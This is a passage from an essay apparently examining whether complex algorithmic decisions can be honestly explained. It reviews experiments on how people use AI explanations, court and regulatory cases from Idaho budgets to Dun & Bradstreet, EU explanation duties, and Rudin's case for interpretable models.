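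Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, found less harm from longer explanations. They recruited 900 people and analyzed the 367 who passed practice questions and did not take too long over an answer. Participants read if-then rules about which foods or medicines suited invented aliens, so that outside knowledge could not help. They used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether it would still be right if the alien's circumstances changed.

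The rules were two to ten lines long. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about six. Neither had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rule spelled out its conditions each time. A lender that shortened a list by grouping factors under a heading such as "financial stability" might therefore make it harder to use.

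Lage and colleagues' participants found questions about changed circumstances much harder than the others, even though they had the whole rule in front of them. In the experiment on length, their odds of answering one correctly were about a fifth of their odds of correctly predicting a recommendation. A refused applicant faces this kind of question.

The results probably differ partly because adding up eight weighted numbers is harder than finding the line of a rule that applies. Lage and colleagues also excluded people who could not do the practice questions. The first premise of the argument from complexity, that people cannot use a long list, therefore seems most secure when they have to combine everything on it. A short list can also help because, according to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), people can make better judgments when someone directs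 their attention to a few relevant features.

### When the AI is wrong

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights had the information to notice this, but in the first two experiments they corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction.

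The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants got a warning about the odd combination of rooms. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the price if they got no warning, but made no significant difference if they did. The researchers think the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. This model had only two features, so its complexity cannot explain the failure.

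Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem among professionals. They randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to see an AI's diagnoses either with or without image-based explanations. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. Each clinician saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

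| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may not have helped at all or may have removed more than half of the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A colleague could have described that mistake in one sentence, but an image-based explanation only marks part of an X-ray and leaves the clinician to work out what the model inferred from it. A written reason might therefore have worked better.

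Reasons might even encourage people to follow bad advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave their own answer, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their minds. For 102 of them, the AI's answer came with SHAP explanations. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was wrong half the time. On average, participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a correct one 0.6 times, so the AI's advice made their answers slightly less accurate.

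Participants who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and participants with either attitude tended to switch to wrong answers more often. When Matschak and colleagues controlled for these attitudes, participants who found the AI more transparent tended to switch to wrong answers less often. These results do not establish what caused what, because the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations and measured the attitudes with a questionnaire after the task. The correlation between seeing explanations and switching to wrong answers was only 0.105, too small to distinguish reliably from zero in a sample of 200.

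Explanations have helped in other experiments. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations improved clinicians' performance, measured by whether they accepted correct recommendations and rejected incorrect ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training read radiology reports. When both the reader and the AI were wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved readers toward the right answer. A plausible reason is that a poor explanation can reveal that the AI has misread something.

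*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, also found conflicting evidence. Explanations often raised clinicians' trust in an AI without making that trust more appropriate, although in some studies they lowered trust in incorrect recommendations. Some experiments cannot show whether trust became more appropriate. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that made people accept all advice would have looked like an improvement.

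### Accepting a decision and finding a mistake in it

An explanation satisfies people if it makes them more willing to accept a decision. It helps them detect mistakes only if it makes them more willing to accept correct decisions than incorrect ones. Researchers can measure this as

P(accept | decision correct) − P(accept | decision incorrect)

An explanation that raises both probabilities by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged, even if everyone who reads it is more satisfied.

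To measure acceptance of court rulings, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing an AI-assisted court case. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and a third received no explanation. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports the results on seven-point scales. Explanations raised confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

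The press release reports no comparison between correct and incorrect rulings, and the averages alone cannot show whether explanations helped people tell them apart. Suppose that 1,000 people lose in court, that 100 of the rulings are wrong, and that 60% of people appeal whether or not the ruling was right. Explanations then reduce the overall rate to 45%, which could happen in either of these ways:

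| | Appeals against correct rulings | Appeals against wrong rulings | Wrong rulings nobody appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 540 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 40 |
| Explanation that only satisfies | 405 of 900 | 45 of 100 | 55 |
| Explanation that reveals mistakes | 360 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 10 |

The two kinds of explanation had similar effects, which suggests that they reduced people's intention to appeal mainly by satisfying them. A general account of how an AI works contains nothing about a person's own case, so it could hardly reveal a mistake in her ruling. Yet it lowered intention to appeal by 0.80 points, compared with 0.93 for the more specific account. The researchers found that explanations built trust mainly by making people feel respected. Feeling respected matters in its own right, but a court could make people feel respected even if its system were too complex for anyone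 to explain case by case.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, also measured how people see a process. In two experiments, people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but the gap narrowed when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret. The preference for human judges seemed to depend largely on beliefs about how accurate and thorough they were. An explanation can change those beliefs without making the rulings more accurate.

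People can find a mistake when an explanation gives them something to check. If an AI reports that 8,051 is not a prime number because it equals 83 × 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm it. If the AI instead reports that the number resembles others that are not prime, the explanation can reassure readers but doesn't let them confirm the answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes earlier research that fits this distinction. Explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, whereas clickable sources encouraged people to accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. The summary also describes people as weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, and reports that explanations reduced overreliance when they were easy to understand.

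A refusal letter can pass this test for some mistakes. An applicant who reads "two missed payments" can check it against her bank statements, and correcting errors in credit files was one of Congress's purposes. But the letter helps only if it lists the mistaken entry. If 40 factors counted equally against her, one of them was an error, and the lender picked four at random, the letter would omit the error 90% of the time.

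### Changing the model but not the letter

None of these experiments isolates the effect of complexity. Lage and colleagues showed people the whole rule, so a more complex rule always came with a more complex explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the number of features, but both models simply added the features up and gave almost the same predictions. Jabbour and colleagues varied whether the model was biased, and Matschak and colleagues used a single model throughout. Most participants were also weighing advice in a simplified task and had no personal stake in the decision.

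A direct test would give people the same letter about models of different complexity. Researchers could build one lending model that adds up four yes/no factors and another that adds up 40, giving those four slightly more weight than the rest. They would choose applicants who have unfavorable answers on every factor and are refused by both models. A letter naming the four factors would be accurate under both models. It would cover everything that counted against the applicant under the smaller model, but little more than a tenth of it under the larger one.

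Participants would play the applicant, and half of those assigned to each model would receive the letter. Everyone would then predict the outcome of 20 changed applications, half of which the model approves, say whether they suspected a mistake in the original decision, and rate how satisfied they were. In some cases, the researchers would plant a false entry in the applicant's file.

For each model, the benefit of the letter is the accuracy of people who received it minus the accuracy of those who did not. Selbst and Barocas's argument predicts a smaller benefit for the larger model. If people were equally satisfied with the letters for both models, that would show they cannot tell when a letter has left out most of what mattered. If the benefit were equally small for both, the problem would lie in how people use reasons and have little to do with complexity.

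Two more groups would help interpret the results. One would see the model's full rule, to test whether anyone could predict the larger model at all. The other would receive letters naming randomly chosen factors. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar check, in which researchers shuffled the contributions in an AI's explanations and showed the results to clinicians without saying they had been shuffled. Researchers could also replace the 40-factor model with one in which four factors interact, to separate the effect of interaction from that of the number of factors.

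The experiment would need only about 380 people, 95 in each of the four main groups, to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference if the letter's benefit is ten percentage points smaller for the larger model. This assumes that people's scores on the 20 predictions have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

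## Notices, court cases and legal duties outside lending

Selbst and Barocas make their claim about organizations that are honest, careful and willing to disclose everything. A real notice therefore supports the claim only if someone who knew the whole decision rule and wanted to explain it still could not have written a good short letter. The best-documented failures outside lending mostly have simpler causes, such as a company keeping its formula secret or an agency writing as little as it could.

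### The reasons Facebook gave for its ads

Facebook puts a button labeled "Why am I seeing this?" beside each ad. Outsiders can check part of the answer by buying ads themselves, because an advertiser knows whom it chose to target. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues did this in a 2018 conference paper, *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. They recruited 35 people, mostly colleagues and relatives, whose browsers recorded every ad they saw and the explanation that came with it. The researchers then ran 135 ad campaigns aimed at these people. The 96 campaigns that reached at least one participant produced 254 explanations to compare with the targeting the researchers had entered.

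A typical explanation began "One reason you're seeing this ad" and named a single attribute, such as an interest in electronic music. In 79 of the campaigns, the researchers targeted only users who had two or three particular attributes, but no explanation named more than one. When the attributes were of the same kind, Facebook always showed the most common. For an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), it mentioned only video games. When the kinds differed, it chose a demographic attribute over an interest, and either of those over a behavior.

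Each of these explanations was true, since only people with every attribute could receive the ad. But the most common attribute narrows the audience least. An advertiser who targeted people by a sensitive behavior could also require that they use Facebook on a mobile device, which about two billion people did. The explanation would then probably mention the device and leave out the sensitive behavior.

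Most explanations continued with "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad" and a mention of age and location. In 65 campaigns, the researchers chose no location, yet every explanation suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people who lived in or near the user's current location. For attributes bought from data brokers, Facebook named the broker but not the attribute.

These gaps came from Facebook's choices about what to show, not from complexity. The targeting rule was two or three conditions joined by "and", so the complete reason would have been shorter than the explanation Facebook gave. Facebook also deliberately left data from brokers off a separate page that showed users what it had inferred about them, on the ground that it had not collected that data itself.

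The complex part comes later, when Facebook runs an auction to decide which advertiser's ad a user sees. The result depends on every competing bid, who else is using the site, and Facebook's matching algorithm. Facebook's explanations did not cover this step, and Andreou and colleagues left it out of their study. A user who wondered why she was seeing one ad rather than another was therefore told only whom the advertiser had wanted to reach.

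In 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, added a section called "Your activity" to its ad explanations. It lists things the user did earlier that influenced which ads she received. According to *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), machine-learning models similar to the ones that inform ad delivery produce this list. This makes the explanation more relevant but much harder to check. Researchers who buy an ad know what targeting they chose, but they have no record of what the delivery model relied on. If ad explanations now fail because of complexity, they probably fail in this section, and researchers could not detect the failure with the method that exposed the earlier gaps.

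### Reasons for removing a post

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send a statement of reasons to users whose posts they remove or hide. The platform must state the facts it relied on, the law or platform rule the post broke, and whether it used automated tools. It must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database.

Such a statement can be short even when a very large model flagged the post, because the platform justifies the removal by citing a written rule. A user who reads "your post offers tobacco for sale, which our rules forbid" can check whether her post does. But she cannot learn from the statement why the model flagged her post and did not flag a similar one, which matters if she suspects that the platform enforces the rule selectively.

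*Behind the Feed* (2026) catalogued 210 notices, labels and controls on six social media platforms, covering recommendations, advertising and moderation. Platforms often disclosed something about their decisions but gave users few ways to verify it or object to it, especially for recommendations. The study covered only what appears on screen, so it could not show whether the explanations were accurate.

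### Idaho's care budgets

About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho were receiving care at home or in the community, and the state set a yearly limit on what each could spend. An assessor visited each person and filled in a form of about six pages. Software then calculated the limit as a scorecard would, starting from a fixed amount and adding or subtracting dollars for each answer. The *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) of the US District Court for the District of Idaho describes the calculation for one woman. Her 2011–12 budget started at $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 because of her age, and gained $8,881.87 because of her living situation, before further adjustments.

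In July 2011 the state changed the tool's starting amount, variables and weights. Many budgets fell, and the notices gave the new total with no reason for the change, according to a case summary by Midpage. The participants sued. They said some benefits had fallen by as much as 42% and that the agency itself had called its methods secret, Courthouse News reported.

The court blocked the cuts, then rejected the new notices the state proposed. *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, published by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the participants, quotes the judge's complaint about one version. That notice told people only "that several factors may have affected their individual budget", without identifying which factors had changed theirs.

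The disputed notice came with a copy of the current year's calculation, which might seem to be a complete explanation. But people wanted to know why their budgets had fallen, and for that they also needed the previous year's figures. Here is an invented example:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | $26,000 | $24,000 |
| Help with toileting | +$9,000 (total support) | +$5,000 (assistance) |
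| Lives with family | −$4,000 | −$4,000 |
| Budget | $31,000 | $25,000 |

Suppose total support would now add $8,000. Of the $6,000 cut, $2,000 comes from the lower starting amount, $1,000 from the lower rate for total support, and $3,000 from the assessor's new opinion that she needs less help. A note from her doctor might restore the last $3,000, but to recover the rest she would have to challenge the tool itself. The state could have explained this in three sentences, so complexity did not prevent it from doing so.

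Even with a clear letter, her budget would have been unreliable. The state started with 3,512 participant records to build the tool but could use only 733, because the rest had missing, mismatched or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million. It knew it should recalculate the tool every year but had not. A program manager estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the tool gave them. When staff could still reconsider budgets by hand, they raised 62% of the ones they reconsidered. People with low budgets were presumably the most likely to ask, so that figure can't be applied to the whole program, but it is high enough to suggest serious errors.

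Even participants who understood the reasons could not be sure of a remedy. They could appeal to a hearing officer, but the US District Court for the District of Idaho noted that the officer had no power to change a budget. The two sides settled in 2016, and the state agreed to develop a new system. According to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work, and the state has yet to put a fair system in place.

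In January 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, began a trial called WISeR in six states, in which private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. Only a licensed clinician can decide that a request does not meet Medicare's coverage rules. The clinician can cite the condition the request failed to meet, however complex the software is. As with a removed post, this reason justifies the outcome but does not show how the software influenced it.

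### Teachers and job applicants

Houston's school district rated teachers by whether their students' test scores rose more or less than a statistical model predicted, and it used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. A private company calculated the ratings and treated its software as a trade secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check their ratings. The district settled later that year.

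Secrecy was the main problem, but disclosure would not have solved everything. The district acknowledged that it could not correct one teacher's score on its own. It would have had to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might have changed other teachers' scores. An exact account of one rating would therefore have included data about many other people. Even a partial explanation could have helped a teacher a good deal, because she could have checked the test records for her own class if the district had shown her which ones it used.

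US job applicants often receive no reasons for a rejection. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, and alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. A federal judge allowed some of his claims to proceed in 2024, and in May 2025 let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies the allegations and says that employers make the hiring decisions. The case cannot show whether giving reasons would have failed, because it is about discrimination and the rejected applicants had no stated reasons to test.

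### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone company in Austria relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet when it refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her more. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records that the information she received suggested very good credit standing, even though the assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

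An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm owed her more. To work out how much more, another court appointed an expert, who listed what she needed:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth and address
- the formula that produced the score
- the value the firm gave her for each factor
- the bands within which different answers received the same value

For an ordinary scorecard, this would be a nearly perfect explanation. Taylor's tenant, for example, would have seen from the bands that another year in her apartment would add no points.

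The expert also wanted the firm to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after, so that the customer could check the firm's explanation. This is a small audit, and it would work well if the score depended on a few factors with broad bands. With a high-dimensional model, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's theorem implies that the customer might need more scores than the firm had ever produced.

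The dispute reached the EU's highest court, which ruled in February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of decisions like this one. The firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula alone, or a detailed description of every step, is not concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation.

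The ruling also requires a firm that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

A firm must therefore give an explanation that is shorter than its full procedure but still describes it accurately. Selbst and Barocas doubt that such an explanation always exists. The court did not have to address that problem, because the firm in this case had withheld its method and apparently misdescribed the result.

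### Sorting the failures by cause

| Case | Decision rule | Main cause of the gap | Could an honest letter have been short? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, choice of audience | Two or three conditions | The company chose to show only one | Yes |
| Facebook, choice between ads | An auction and learned models | Unknown | Unknown |
| Idaho budgets | A sum of dollar amounts | Secrecy and uninformative notices, made worse by bad data | Yes |
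| Houston teachers | A statistical model of the whole district | Secrecy | Partly |
| Workday | Not public | Applicants had no stated reasons to test | Unknown |
| Dun & Bradstreet | A score based on personal data | Secrecy, and information that contradicted the score | Probably |

No case in the table is a clear example of what Selbst and Barocas describe. In the two cases with the best evidence about the rule, Idaho and Facebook's choice of audience, the rule was simple enough to state in a few lines. Outsiders know least about the cases with complex rules. Houston comes closest, but the difficulty there was that a teacher's score depended on other people's data, which takes only a sentence to explain.

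These cases weaken the common assumption that when an organization doesn't give a person a proper reason for a decision made with an algorithm, the algorithm is too complicated to explain. In Idaho, that assumption would have drawn attention away from a spreadsheet that the state could have handed over.

### What Article 86 requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates its own right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and public benefits. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can demand that the organization explain, clearly and meaningfully, what part the AI system played and what "the main elements of the decision" were. *Against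 Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) sets out the full provision.

The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because the EU's consumer credit directive has its own duty to explain. But *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) uses credit scoring as an example of a system subject to the AI Act's explanation duties. A refused borrower has a right to an explanation on either reading, but the wording of the right differs.

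Under Article 86, an employer might explain a rejection by saying, "The software ranked you 212th of 300 applicants, and our recruiters read only the top 50." This describes the role of the AI system clearly, even if the software has a billion parameters. The "main elements of the decision" are harder to explain, because the phrase implies that some elements counted much more than others. If the ranking depended on 40 features of similar weight, the employer could pick any four and call them the main ones, much as lenders do with Taylor's eight factors.

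The employer also has to explain software that it probably bought from a vendor. The AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to supply technical documentation and guidance on interpreting the output. If a vendor supplies only a score and a general description, even an honest employer could have little to pass on.

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that New York City requires bias audits and notice for automated hiring tools, and that a Colorado law due to take effect on January 1, 2027 requires explanations of consequential decisions. In lending, the CFPB withdrew its circulars on complex algorithms in May 2025, but lenders still have a statutory duty to give reasons.

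### Whether a highly complex model could comply

With many complex models, a company could probably meet these duties for many decisions. It can always list the personal data it used. It can also change one item, run the model again and report the result, which accurately describes the model's behavior however complicated the model is. Following the Court of Justice's suggestion about different data would take little more than this.

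The phrase "principles actually applied" sets a stricter test. Suppose a company finds a simple rule that matches its model's decisions for 95% of people and puts that rule in its letters. For those people the rule gives the right outcome, though it may still misdescribe how the model reached it. For the other 5%, the rule predicts acceptance even though the company rejected them. The company can identify these people by comparing the rule's result with the decision, and it can't honestly tell them that it applied the rule. It could look for a different short explanation of their cases, but for some there may be none. The company would then have to breach the duty or stop using the model to decide those cases.

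In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compared the available methods for explaining AI decisions with the requirements of several areas of European law. They concluded that the methods fully satisfied none of these requirements, and found particular problems with the correctness of the explanations.

Sovrano and colleagues rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties that the AI Act might require. No method received more than 4 for covering a model's full rationale. Anchors and a popular counterfactual tool each received 1 for stability, so similar people may get quite different explanations. SHAP received 5 both for naming only features that matter and for missing none. The scores are relative and based on the researchers' reading of the literature, which they revised from drafts by ChatGPT. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance.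 SHAP's top scores are hard to reconcile with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem that two models can have identical SHAP values even if they respond to a feature in opposite ways.

The GDPR also requires that people be able to contest a decision. On this point, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) raises a different objection. It considers someone who compares an explanation with common sense. For example, she learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chance of approval, which seems absurd. Selbst and Barocas regarded such a mismatch as a basis for contesting a decision.

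Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if her intuition is right, the mismatch establishes only that the model is wrong about somebody near her. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment:

| Amount requested | True chance of repayment | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 60% | 55% |
| $12,000 | 58% | 57% |

The model's estimate rises with the size of the loan when it should fall, so the model is inaccurate. But both estimates and both true figures are far below 80%, so refusing her was correct by the lender's own standard. Counterfactuals and anchors have a similar weakness, in that they can reveal that some nearby decision is wrong without revealing that hers is.

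This limit has nothing to do with how many factors the model uses, since the example has only one. It suggests that the law may expect too much of explanations even for simple models. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would give a person better grounds:

- Equally good models disagree about her. If 70 of 100 such models refuse her and 30 accept her, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, whichever decision is right.
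- The company used false information about her, and the model accepts her once she corrects it.
- She has relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as the early drafts of an essay that software has flagged as cheating.

They say the GDPR arguably entitles people to such evidence already. A company could provide it however complex its model is, although training many models and answering individual queries would cost money. Their framework deliberately holds a company to its own goals, such as lending to people who will repay. Someone who objects that the company used her neighborhood as a stand-in for race has a different complaint, and she still needs to know which features counted.

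Górski would solve the problem by reading the right more broadly. He regards technical explanations as a "regulatory fiction" when they satisfy the law on paper but are useless to consumers, such as a statement that being 55 contributed 40% to a refusal. He wants companies to justify decisions by legal and social norms, whatever the model's internal logic. Such a justification can be short for any model, and it addresses rules that are easy to follow but hard to defend, like the one about web browsers. But if this were all the law required, a company could give a respectable reason that played no part in the decision. The Court of Justice seems to exclude that by insisting on the principles "actually applied", so a company would need to give both the justification and a faithful account of what its model did.

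### How cases come to light

The lack of clear court cases is weak evidence that complexity rarely makes explanations fail. People tend to sue when something is visibly wrong, such as a letter that gives no reason or contradicts the decision. A complex model would more likely produce a letter listing four plausible factors, each of them true. The recipient would have no cause to suspect that 36 others mattered just as much, and would probably never consult a lawyer.

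Litigation is also expensive compared with what most people stand to gain. The Idaho participants' lawyers earned $400,234 in fees over four years, partly for investigating a budget tool that only added and subtracted. The Austrian customer's case, over a contract worth €120 a year, was still in progress more than five years after a court first ruled in her favor. Few people would go through litigation like this to find out how a much more complicated model had affected them.

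Even a successful lawsuit may not reveal the model. The Houston teachers' case ended in a settlement without the company publishing its software. Judges can often decide a case without learning how a system works. For example, a court can find a notice too vague without asking whether a better one was possible. In Idaho, unusually, an injunction required the state to hand over the documents behind its calculations.

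Andreou and colleagues avoided these problems by creating the decisions themselves, so they did not need anyone to notice a fault or file a complaint. Their sample of users was small and far from typical, but one counterexample is enough to show that explanations can be incomplete. Researchers could use the same approach to test whether complexity makes a notice fail, if a company let them submit invented applications and compare its notices with the model that produced the decisions.

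## Simpler models or testing in place of reasons

If a lender's model is too complex to explain honestly in a few short reasons, the lender can replace it with one that people can understand. Or it can keep the model and justify it in another way, such as by testing its accuracy or recording how developers built it.

### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for using simpler models. These models, which she calls interpretable, have a form that people can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules or a scorecard with a few whole-number points. They need no separate explanation because anyone can see the rules they apply. Rudin calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate. When the data form a table of meaningful features, such as age and income, she finds that simple and complex models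 often perform about equally well.

One of Rudin's examples is a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors and whose accuracy Dressel and Farid matched using two. But Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much complexity adds to accuracy.

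Her evidence from credit is more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that required entrants to build an inscrutable model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. She reports that readable models performed as well as the others on FICO's data.

Readability can also improve accuracy. When Rudin's team worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the methods they tried on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the results and correcting the errors they found in the data.

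To find a short rule list, a program can search for the one that minimizes

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

When λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point. This search is very hard in the worst case, but it took less than a minute on the Florida data.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin explains these results with the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. It is the set of models that predict almost as well as the best one:

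{ f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε }

Here F is the set of models being considered, f* is the most accurate of them, and ε is the loss of accuracy the user will accept. Because data are limited, many different models can fit them almost equally well. Rudin argues that if the set of these almost equally accurate models is large and varied, it probably includes some that a simple model can closely approximate, so it may also include that simple model.

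Suppose 1,000 simple models are scattered at random among all possible models. If the Rashomon set contains 1% of all models, it has a greater than 99.99% chance of including at least one simple model. If it contains only 0.01%, the chance is about 10%.

However, simple models are not scattered at random. If an outcome depended on the parity of 20 random bits, any rule that used fewer than 20 of them would be right only half the time, even if many complex models predicted the outcome well. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, object that Rudin gives no independent reason to think that Rashomon sets are usually large or that large ones contain simple models. They add that a decision tree becomes unreadable if it grows large enough, and that people may be unable to find a good simple model in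 reasonable time even if they know it exists. Rudin's argument explains why readable models sometimes do well, but establishing that a readable model does well in a particular case requires a comparison on the data in question.

### Comparisons with newer models

The most accurate models for tabular data have changed since Rudin wrote. The complex models she compared with simpler ones included boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Newer models include tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are neural networks trained in advance on many synthetic datasets. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes their processing as opaque, although it finds some interpretable structure inside them.

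These networks often beat boosted trees. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers by default risk more accurately than CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 datasets. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, across 49 datasets. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. Results on medical data are more mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on four of eight clinical datasets and lower on the other four.

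All of these comparisons are between inscrutable models, so they do not measure the cost of readability, but they do raise the standard that a readable model has to meet. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) provides a direct test. Its readable model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a curve for each feature and adds up the results, so that people can inspect each curve. On a test set of 88,413 people, the models scored as follows:

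| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | Readable | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.8439 |
| TabICL | Tabular foundation model | 0.8440 |

The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as negligible. The readable model also scored everyone in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes. But the foundation models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.83 with the readable model's, so some people would probably get a different result from a model that was equally accurate overall.

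This is one medical task, and a readable model may do worse on loan data, where TabPFN-3 has moved ahead of CatBoost. Even a two-percentage-point drop in accuracy would mean 2,000 more mistakes in every 100,000 lending decisions. Rudin suggests that the law could require companies that introduce inscrutable models to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. A stricter version of her proposal would ban inscrutable models from some high-stakes uses whenever an equally accurate readable model exists.

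### Images and text

Rudin's case is weaker for images and text. Crook and colleagues point out that researchers spent decades designing features for these tasks by hand, with poor results, before networks that learn their own features did much better. Almost anyone can recognize a bird, but nobody can define one in terms of pixels. Crook and colleagues infer that some tasks depend on patterns too complex for a simple model to use. They also want the two approaches compared at equal effort, because researchers might learn a good deal about an inscrutable model if they spent as long studying it as Rudin would spend building a readable one.

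Rudin's alternative for images is a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might match a bird's head to the head of a known clay-colored sparrow, then add up many such weighted similarities to identify the species. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. The matches explain the decision faithfully because the network uses them to make it. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so a person can see that two heads matched without being able to follow how the network compared them.

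Grote (2023, *The Allure of Simplicity*) thinks this kind of partly readable network is more promising for medicine than fully simple models, which may not be feasible there.

### Readable models without short reasons

Making a model readable does not guarantee short reasons for its decisions. Suppose a lender asks 12 yes/no questions, gives one point for each yes, and requires eight points for approval. Anyone can apply this rule in their head. The lender refuses an applicant who answers yes to five questions and no to seven.

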